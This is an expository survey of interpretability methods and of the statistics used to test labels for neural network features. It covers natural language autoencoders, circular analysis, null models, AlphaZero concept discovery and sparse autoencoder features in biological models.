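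To reduce false claims, the researchers added a short final phase of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the text and several possible continuations. The training rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Accuracy rose substantially with little loss elsewhere, except that the NLA became less likely to detect a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

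Applying this reward throughout training made the explanations vague. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described it as an academic event involving Korean language or culture, which is accurate but less informative. Even the short version of the reward does not address the main criticism, because the judge was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state.

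Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that combined the extra layers, the earlier positions and the short accuracy phase, and it beat the standard NLA on most of their tests. One exception was a test of whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer to a question. Neither the new design nor longer training improved results on that test, perhaps because a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

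They also found that longer training can hurt the explanations. Every test score improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept rising, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written and which method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because a description has limited space, so details that help rebuild the activation can displace details that matter to an auditor. For example, the explanations from an NLA that read 12 neighbouring activations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

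Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself so that its activations are easier to read. The method, RECAP, attaches linear probes to a layer while the model is learning and minimises

language-modelling error + w × probe error

The probes must predict chosen facts about the text, such as which of 64 words have occurred recently, and w sets how much their errors count. In the artificial stories and marketplaces, new verbalizers then described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. In the small model Pythia-160M, new probes detected the 64 words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from about 0.8, while the model's predictions barely got worse. The verbalizer improved less. In the main comparison, 44% of the words it named were in the text, compared with 6% for an ordinary model.

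RECAP has to be part of the target model's training, so it can't be used on a network that nobody can retrain. If training continues without the probes, the benefit fades within a few hundred steps. The model also may not use the information that RECAP makes readable. In Dingeto's test, altering the chosen information barely changed the model's behaviour. The method also needs a list of facts in advance. For words not on the list, a probe was no better at catching the verbalizer's false statements than it was on an ordinary model.

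## When a label only confirms itself

An analyst who has named a direction, a cluster or an activation will normally test the name before relying on it. What a pass is worth depends on how often a false name would pass the same test. The likelihood ratio expresses this as one number:

ratio = chance of passing if the label is true / chance of passing if the label is false

A pass multiplies the odds that a label is true by the ratio of the test's pass rate for true labels to its pass rate for false ones. Suppose the analyst gives a label a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. If the test passes 90% of true labels and 15% of false ones, the ratio is 6, so a pass raises the odds to 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. If the test passes 90% of both, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

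A check is circular if a label would pass it even if the label were false, because the check reuses what produced the label. A check is confirmatory if a false label would probably fail it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures both halves of the ratio by running tests on genuine candidates and on candidates known to be empty or wrong. In physics, for example, a simplified description of a system should predict its own future. A description that assigns 0 to every state does this perfectly, since the next value is always 0 too. It passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems, although it contains no information about any of them. In another set of systems, where the right answers were known, the same requirement accepted all 24 correct descriptions and 47 of 72 incorrect ones, so correct descriptions passed only 1.5 times as often. Also requiring descriptions to preserve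 certain quantities chosen in advance eliminated all 72 incorrect ones and kept all 24 correct ones.

The ratio also depends on which false labels the analyst considers. For example, a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score easily separates an explanation from one for another conversation, but barely separates it from a matched rival.

We can estimate how often false labels pass by testing how well a rule scores without reading the label. Chen found one such rule for Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests and another for OpenAI's original neuron explanations. The OpenAI files list each neuron's most activating passages first, so the second rule predicts activity in the first five passages. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. Chen counts a score as evidence for an explanation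 only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation and swapping in another feature's explanation removes that advantage.

### Finding groups and testing them on the same data

Suppose a layer's activations, measured along one direction, follow a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst records 100 of them, splits them at the median into a "low" group and a "high" group, and tests whether the two groups differ.

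The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 and the lower half −0.8, so the means differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. Values within each half are closer together than in the whole sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The t-statistic divides the difference by its standard error:

t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above 2 as evidence of a real difference. Here it is 13, even though there is only one group, and more data raises it further, to about 130 with 10,000 draws. Two real groups would also pass the test, so the ratio is 1. K-means with K = 2 would split the data in nearly the same place, so an analyst who clusters activations and then tests the clusters on the same activations has the same problem.

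Statisticians call this double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines it as using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse the selection, when the result is not independent of the selection. The paper demonstrates it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was alive or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick brain locations that responded differently across conditions. They split the scans into halves only after that, and tested whether response patterns from one half could identify the conditions in the other.

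The method identified both the kind of object and the judging task more than 90% of the time. It did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers kept the test data out of the selection step, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and on the task in the real scans. Accuracy for the kind of object in the real scans fell to about 75% but remained significant. Double dipping had produced one false finding and exaggerated a true one. Splitting the data did not help because the selection had already used both halves. The held-out test of Bag-of-Dims concepts has the same weakness.

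Kriegeskorte and colleagues then examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of them, and another 14% did not give enough detail to tell. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some claims did not depend on the distorted result and some distortions may have been small.

The damage depends on how strong the real effect is. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated data and counted how often a standard 90% confidence interval contained the true value, which should happen 90% of the time.

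| What the analyst measures | No real effect | Medium effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-scoring of several candidates | 1% | 78% | 89% |
| The difference between two clusters | 37% | 86% | 91% |

An analyst who scores thousands of features and reports the best one is in the situation shown in the first row. When the effect is strong, this selection nearly always finds the right feature and needs little correction. The problem is worst when the structure is faint, and an analyst studying an unfamiliar network doesn't know in advance whether the structure is faint.

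### Corrections for clustering

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) show in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that finding clusters in one sample and testing them in another does not solve the problem. To test the clusters in new data, the analyst has to assign the new points to them using the same values that the test compares. In the median example, if the analyst applied the cut-off from the first 100 draws to 100 new ones, the new draws above it would again average about 1.6 more than those below it.

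Gao and colleagues instead correct the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups have the same true mean. They calculate it using only datasets that would have produced the same clusters. Their method moves the two clusters closer or further apart, keeping everything else fixed, and finds the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. It then compares the observed distance with what chance would produce within that range.

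For the median split, suppose the means differ by 1.596 and the two middle draws are 0.025 apart, which is typical for 100 draws. If the halves move more than 0.025 closer together, they overlap, and the median no longer separates them. The relevant datasets are those with a difference of at least 1.571. Two fixed groups of 50 with the same true mean would almost never differ this much, but among the datasets that reach 1.571, about 37% also reach 1.596. The corrected p-value is 0.37, which is no evidence for two groups.

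This correction requires a clustering procedure that the analyst can write down exactly, so it can't account for informally trying different layers and settings. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the confidence intervals can also be extremely wide when a small change in the data would have changed the selected result.

Data thinning is more flexible. The analyst generates random noise with the same spread as the noise in the data, then adds it to one copy of the data and subtracts it from another. If the generated noise and the original noise both follow bell curves, the errors in the two copies are independent, so the analyst can find clusters in one copy and test them in the other. *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) points out that this is a valid test of a slightly different question, since the clusters come from a noisier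 version of the data.

Researchers developed these methods for measurements such as gene activity in single cells, where noise has a clear meaning. A network normally produces the same activation for the same input, so the variation comes from the choice of inputs. The analyst has to decide how much of it to treat as noise.

Testing the groups on another quantity avoids part of the problem. For example, an analyst might group reviews by their activations and then check whether the replies differ in length. A difference would show that the activations are related to length, but not that the reviews fall into naturally separate groups. If someone divides people into tall and short, the tall group will weigh more on average, even though height has no natural break.

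### Whether reusing data inflates errors

Rubin (2024) argues in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* that critics of double dipping misdescribe the problem. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, such as "these groups have the same mean". Rubin distinguishes statistical errors, which come from random sampling, from theoretical errors, in which a researcher misinterprets a result. In Rubin's view, a researcher may use one result to form a hypothesis and then test it on the same data, as long as the test result is independent of the first result. The reasoning is circular only if the researcher uses the same result both to form the hypothesis and to support it, which Rubin classifies as a theoretical error.

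Kriegeskorte and colleagues agree that selection is harmless when the later result is independent of the selection. So the dispute over the median split is mainly about what to call the mistake.

The disagreement matters more when an analyst runs many tests. In Rubin's example, someone throws a 20-sided die until it shows an 8. Rubin correctly says that the chance of an 8 on the successful throw was 5%, even though the chance of at least one 8 in 20 throws is 64%. But someone who hears only about the successful throw needs to know how often luck would produce such a report. If an analyst tests 16,000 false feature labels and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 800 will pass. Rubin accepts that selective reporting can mislead people about a theory but denies that it changes the error rate of each test. Even so, the error rate of a single test is not enough to judge one of those 800 labels.

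Reusing data can also make errors occur together. *Data Gluttony* (2025) gives the example of a trial that compares several treatments with the same control group. If that group is unusual by chance, many comparisons can be wrong at once. The same could happen to an analyst who tests hundreds of labels against the same background passages.

### Labels that restate the output

Suppose adding a direction to the restaurant-review network makes its replies include apologies, so an analyst names the direction "apology". If someone asks why a particular reply contained an apology, the analyst might answer that the apology direction was active. This identifies a place in the network, but the word "apology" only restates what was in the reply. The answer would seem just as plausible if the direction tracked low ratings or complaints about cold food.

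*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) describes a medical version of this mistake. The standard definition of sepsis relies on a score calculated from measurements such as creatinine and urine output. The paper cites an overview of 22 studies that trained models to predict sepsis. All but one used a fixed rule of this kind to label which patients had sepsis, and their data included the rule's measurements. A model can then make nearly perfect predictions by rediscovering the rule, but it will fail on patients whose measurements are missing.

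To detect this, Hagmann and Riezler fit simple, readable models to different combinations of inputs. If a model can reproduce the label almost exactly from a few inputs, and adding the others doesn't improve it, those few inputs probably define the label.

A label derived from a model's outputs needs to be tested on an effect that wasn't used to choose the label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example using sparse autoencoders for two small language models. The researchers used separate texts to train the autoencoders, name the features and test the names. They named each feature after the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. They then removed the feature's contribution and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that token in particular.

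This test supported 45% of the strongly associated features that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. Passing is therefore good evidence for a feature's label, but failing is weaker evidence against it, because other parts of the network can compensate when the feature is removed.

### Judges that share the labeller's mistakes

If the model that judges a description makes the same mistake as the labeller, the mistake will not show in the score. Suppose a judge passes 90% of true descriptions and 20% of false ones, so a true description is 4.5 times as likely to pass as a false one. If the judge shares the labeller's mistake in half of the false cases, and passes all of those and 20% of the rest, it passes 60% of false descriptions. A true description is then only 1.5 times as likely to pass as a false one.

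*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested whether a feature description keeps its score when reworded. The same model, Gemini Flash, wrote the new wordings and scored them, so the paper acknowledges that the descriptions may look more stable than they are.

Researchers can also miss shared mistakes because they tend to investigate disagreements. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a manual review of 100 explanations that a judge model had scored zero. The reviewers attributed only 27% of these scores to the model that wrote the explanations, compared with 43.5% to poor automatic labels, which served as the answer key, and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Most of the rest involved features that are too rarely active to describe well. If the explanation, the label and the judge had all agreed on the same wrong answer, the explanation would not have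 scored zero, so nobody would have inspected it.

*DECODE* (2026) presents a tool that looks for agreement among several explanations and scoring methods. Agreement helps catch random mistakes but not shared ones. Using a different model as the judge may help a little, though models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. An intervention on the target model is a better check, because its result does not depend on the labeller's judgement. Someone still has to interpret the result, so it is best to write down the expected result beforehand.

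### Keeping the labels that make sense

An analyst can also keep only the directions whose names seem sensible. Any large collection of directions will contain some that look meaningful by chance. If 5% of 16,000 meaningless directions looked meaningful, the analyst would have 800 convincing examples, and publishing only those would make the method look much better than it is. In an unfamiliar network, selecting for sensible names also discards whatever is strange, which may be what the analyst wanted to find.

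Reporting failures lets readers see how much selection took place. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports all 141 hypotheses its researchers tested about the shape of activations in biological models. About 40 gave at least somewhat positive results. Roughly 27 of these survived a first comparison with data that lacked the structure in question, and fewer than 15 survived a stricter one.

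The problem remains when an AI agent does the search. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested AI agents on datasets that contained no real effect. When an agent reported a strong effect, it had usually misread the significance test, or had tried several statistical models and relied on the most significant result.

### Dead salmons and null models

Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and compare it against a null model. They call a false explanation a "dead salmon" when a method produces it for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

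Their demonstration uses BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations for each sentence, and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Several directions of high variation correlated significantly with sentiment at the usual 5% level, and a probe predicted it better than chance.

Méloux and colleagues admit that the correlations are easy to dismiss, because a standard correction for running many tests should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because even random activations depend on the input, and words such as "terrible" indicate sentiment.

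They distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail:

1. The estimate is unreliable. It changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple tests.
2. The type of explanation is wrong, so even the best one of that type fits the network poorly.
3. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
4. The measurement doesn't match the claim. For example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and then reports that the network computes sentiment.

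The random BERT example combines unreliable estimates with a claim that doesn't match the method behind it. Such mismatches may be common. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used several language models to compare claims from interpretability research with the methods behind them. Each model classified between 34% and 51% of the claims as stronger than the method supported. These figures are rough because the models agreed with one another only moderately.

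To test a finding against a null model, a researcher applies the same method to B comparison networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of comparison networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 comparison networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can be enough to reach the usual 5% threshold.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 partly or fully randomised networks for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In the third task, probes predicted the location of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes given only the numbers that represent the input words explained about 45% of the variance.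 Passing those numbers through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained network had therefore learned something about geography in its later layers, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

These results show that the probe's score is weak evidence that BERT's trained layers added information about sentiment to the activations. The activations may still contain that information. The control tasks for probes instead test how much the probe could have memorised by itself.

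A researcher can also randomise only one part of the network, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version of the same network. Each comparison rules out a different explanation. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes between the null hypothesis a researcher wants to test and the one a statistic tests. A researcher may want to reject "the network doesn't use sentiment", but a comparison with random weights can only reject "training didn't make sentiment easier to read". Beating a random baseline for a sparse autoencoder likewise shows that training mattered, but not that a feature's name is right.

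### When incompatible explanations fit equally well

Null models do not help when several explanations of a trained network fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this ambiguity the deeper problem and illustrate it with a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X.

A common test of an explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and see whether the output stays the same. Suppose a network has two interchangeable parts, A and B, and either one alone produces the right output. The test will then accept an explanation that names A, one that names B, or one that names both. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether to name A or B, because the two are interchangeable.

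A further intervention distinguishes these explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but someone who thinks that only B matters would predict 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. In the original test, the likelihood ratio between these explanations stayed at 1 however much data the researcher collected.

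In this example the researchers knew which interventions to try. In a large network, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention will reveal them. Until someone finds that intervention, Méloux and colleagues would have the researcher report every explanation that still fits. For a bootstrapped label, this might mean writing "apology or low rating" instead of choosing the name that sounds better.

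Méloux and colleagues also discuss views that differ from theirs. One is that the failures come from particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the flexibility of probes, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. A realist might say that a network implements one particular algorithm, which research should recover. Méloux and colleagues accept that this may be true, but researchers would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation, which helps in many cases but fails for A and B. Some statisticians would treat explanations only as descriptive summaries of what a network computes. Méloux and colleagues accept this for descriptive claims, but many interpretability claims are about what would happen if someone changed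 the network.

The last view is the pragmatic one, that an explanation should be judged by whether it is useful. One objection is that a benchmark without a null model can still give a high score to a dead salmon artifact. This objection is only partly convincing. If a label helps an engineer detect harmful text better than existing tools do, it is useful however a random network would score. The engineer needs a null model only when citing that success as evidence of what the network represents.

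Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their demands because it is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. Much of the work on bootstrapped labels is exploratory.

### When bootstrapping is legitimate

Taking a label from the network's own activations or outputs is not circular in itself. Scientists often draw categories from the same data they then use those categories to sort. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by weight and behaviour, and left gaps where the pattern seemed to require an undiscovered element. In 1871 he predicted the properties of several of these missing elements. Chemists discovered gallium four years later, and its properties were close to his predictions for one of the gaps. Although Mendeleev built the table from known elements, a wrong table would have been unlikely to predict the density of an unknown metal.

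Forbidding this kind of exploration would leave researchers with nothing new to test. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey: "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" A bootstrapped label is legitimate if it leads to a prediction that played no part in producing the label and that would probably turn out wrong if the label were false.

For the restaurant-review network, an analyst needs a case where "apology" and "low rating" lead to different predictions. Some customers give five stars but mention that a waiter spilled wine on them, and the owner's reply apologises. The direction should be active for these reviews if it stands for an apology, but not if it stands for a low rating. The analyst should choose the reviews and the threshold for "active" before looking at the activations, and report how many other names and directions she tried.

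The label should also predict more than people could work out without it. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade may have presented existing knowledge as a discovery through circular reasoning. He proposes building that knowledge into a benchmark model and testing each new claim against it. For "apology", the benchmark could be a simple search for complaints in the review. If the search predicts apologies as well as the direction does, the label adds little to what the analyst could learn by reading the reviews.

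Suppose the direction is active only for five-star reviews that complain about staff. The analyst might then change the label to "apology for staff behaviour". This revision is reasonable and probably an improvement, but the analyst needs new reviews to test it, because the reviews that led to it can't also confirm it.

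## Networks that know things people do not

An analyst can collect new reviews to test the label "apology" because she already knows what an apology is. But a network that outperforms every human expert may rely on ideas that no analyst has had. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move that surprised both the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol. A list of Go concepts written before that game would probably have left out the idea behind the move.

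McGrath and colleagues mostly probed AlphaZero for chess concepts that people had already written down. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack. Their method uses example positions to convey a concept, so nobody has to name it at any stage. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

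### Comparing the chosen line with rejected ones

AlphaZero picks a move by running its network inside a search that explores many possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line, meaning a sequence of moves and replies, and many lines that it rated lower. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference and that the network represents this concept as a direction v. If the preferred line increases the concept, for instance by making the player's pieces more active, its positions should lie further along v than those of a rejected line:

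v · a_t ≥ v · b_t for every move t

Here a_t is the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, b_t is the same for the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. When the preferred line avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines with similar ratings, since AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

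Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which favours vectors that are mostly zeros. Suppose the preferred line produces the activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and the rejected line produces (1, 1) and (1, 3). The vector (1, 0) gives 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1, so it passes. The vector (0, 1) fails on the second move, with 2 against 3. The vector (3, 1) passes too, but it is larger than necessary. (A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as written, so a practical version has to require some minimum difference.)

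One of the layers that the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers, so a vast range of vectors can satisfy the conditions from a single pair of lines. They therefore added rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves, and each added line imposes more conditions. The extra conditions make v less likely to mix several concepts, but don't rule this out. The method also looks for one concept per plan, although a plan may depend on several.

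The researchers looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points in Elo, the standard chess rating, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker.

They chose layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. At layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters'. On the raw board the numbers were almost equal, at 728 and 730, so more varied positions don't seem to explain the difference.

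### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Most vectors found this way are of little use. Some represent familiar concepts, and others fit only the position they came from. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples.

For each vector, they searched for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher along v than a rejected one at every move. They call these positions prototypes. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

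For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes did much better on new prototypes of the same concept. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. But the prototype-trained students also improved more on random positions than the comparison students did. The prototypes may be unusually instructive, in which case only part of the gain comes from the concept itself.

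The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of directions from AlphaZero's games and another from grandmasters' games, running both through AlphaZero's network. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of each set:

novelty = error with human-game directions − error with AlphaZero-game directions

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

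This is an imperfect measure of what people don't know. Grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's own games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage in rebuilding them.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all holders of a current or former world championship title. Each player received three or four concepts, different from those of the other players, and the study had three phases:

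1. The player solved four puzzles for each concept, without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster plays a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, lets a black pawn attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This gives Black a free move, but the pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less, and still have the better position. White would be losing there if the black pawn were not on h6.

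All four players solved more puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's lines:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But because scores change by whole puzzles, this pattern implies an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts, so the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

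### What the improvement shows

The study reports no comparison group for the grandmasters. Some student networks learned from random AlphaZero positions, but no grandmaster did. The players may therefore have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, for example that it often chooses a quiet regrouping move over an attack and gives less weight to material. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two phases may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They argue that players at this level already do so routinely, which makes priming less likely but doesn't rule it out.

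Each player studied different concepts, so the researchers could have helped settle the question by also testing each player on concepts that only another player had studied. Players who had learned specific concepts should improve more on the concepts they had studied, while players who had learned AlphaZero's general style should improve about equally on both sets.

Even a gain limited to the studied concept would not show that the player had grasped what the vector v encodes, because a concept's prototypes may share other things too. If most of them have a blocked centre and a solution that moves the queen backwards, a player could learn "when the centre is blocked, retreat the queen" and solve many of the new puzzles without learning what v encodes. The researchers reduced this problem by asking players to explain their thinking, and in the 2023 version a right move counted as wrong if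 the reasoning was wrong. That rules out lucky guesses, but a player could still reach AlphaZero's move by sound reasoning that differs from AlphaZero's computation. Better evidence would come from positions that look like the prototypes but where v favours a different plan.

The researchers had trouble saying what they had taught. The bishop puzzle belongs to a concept on which one player's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit much good chess, and they concede that it is unclear what the examples have in common. They also linked the concept's vector to known concepts, such as White's control of space and recapturing pieces, but these links only roughly place the concept and don't define it. The researchers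 suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word, as Hewitt and colleagues also argued.

Teaching is still a useful test because a concept can be taught even when no one can name it. The players had not seen the puzzles before, so a vector that encoded nothing general would have been unlikely to help solve them. The results are moderate evidence that top players can learn something from AlphaZero's lines, and weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts in the vectors.

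### Features without annotations in biological models

Existing lists of concepts are also incomplete in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and short recurring patterns in the chain, called motifs, often mark places where the protein binds to something. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of one class of motifs contained only about 350 by 2025, because identifying motifs by experiment is slow. A model trained on a vast number of protein sequences may have learned motifs that the database lacks.

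Researchers usually compare a protein model's features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators record what is known about individual proteins. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a dictionary of 20,480 atoms for the model ESM2-3B had good matches for 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. Dictionaries for a much smaller version of ESM2 had good matches for at most 95. But the larger model's dictionary had only 2,677 good matches between an atom and a concept, so at least 87% of its atoms did not match any of the concepts well.

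*RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to predict protein structures, reports a similar proportion with a list of more than 9,000 concepts. Its labelling rule named 13.7% of the features in one dictionary, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary, so chance does not explain most of the named features. The unnamed features could represent unknown biology, known biology that nobody has recorded for those proteins, or nothing coherent. The scores can't be used to distinguish these cases, because a missing annotation is counted as evidence that the protein lacks the property.

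When people can't say what a feature represents, a language model can still write a description of it. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from another protein model, all described by GPT-5 agents. These features may be clearer than RumiFold's, but here too a plausible description doesn't show that a feature is real.

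Unmatched features can also reveal errors in the databases. *InterPLM* (2024) found coherent features in ESM-2 that had no counterpart among existing annotations, and used features to propose missing annotations. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, checked features against more than 20 sources of annotations and against the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. If a feature is active on parts of different proteins that fold in the same way, it probably marks a real structural unit, even if no database lists it. Comparing shapes doesn't require a labeller's vocabulary, but it isn't fully independent of the model's input, because similar sequences tend to fold into similar shapes.

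Some predictions could be tested directly in a laboratory. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied a model that predicts the melting temperature of nanobodies, a kind of small antibody. This is the temperature at which they lose their shape. Features associated with high melting temperatures corresponded to known stabilising bonds, but also to amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. An experimenter could replace one of these amino acids and measure the melting temperature again. If it didn't change, the amino acid would probably not be stabilising in that nanobody.

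Dictionaries can also lack the knowledge researchers hoped to find. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, using data from experiments that turn down individual genes. It found that the features captured a good deal of organised biology but little information about which genes control which others.

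### A virus feature on new genomes

Bacterial genomes often contain prophages, which are stretches of DNA inserted by viruses. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms. Its developers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature, number 19746, that seemed to detect prophages.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested this label on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it was noisy throughout, or active in places with no prophage. The researchers smoothed its activity along the genome, merged nearby peaks and discarded weak ones. The result scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

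A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher. The feature did well for something found without labels, but someone who had seen only the genomes where it works would have trusted the description "prophage" too much.

*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the same dictionary to look for features linked to other kinds of DNA. It used the same data to choose the features and to display them, so it warns readers to treat them only as candidates.

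The reference data in LAMBDA also had gaps. Classifiers based on several DNA models flagged 305 regions that the data didn't list as prophages. Lindsey and colleagues checked all of them by hand for genes that viruses need, such as those for building a viral shell. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the others showed only weak signs of a virus or seemed to be other kinds of mobile DNA. These regions would be a good further test of feature 19746, which was not used to find them. If the feature were also active on the other mobile DNA, "prophage" would be too narrow a name for it.

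### An unexpected signal in blood

A feature with a familiar name can still point to something new. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) studied Pleiades, a model the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Prima Mente had used the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, a common chemical mark, so Goodfire expected the detection to rely mostly on methylation.

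Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and estimated how strongly each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments. Researchers had used fragment length to detect cancer but had not studied it systematically in Alzheimer's.

To test the idea outside the network, Goodfire computed 2,478 statistics about fragment lengths, kept the 11 that were most consistently useful, and fitted a simple classifier to them. It then tried the classifier on 25 people from a separate study. The table gives the AUROC for this test, with 95% confidence intervals.

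| Measurements used | AUROC | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Fragment length, methylation and cell types | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

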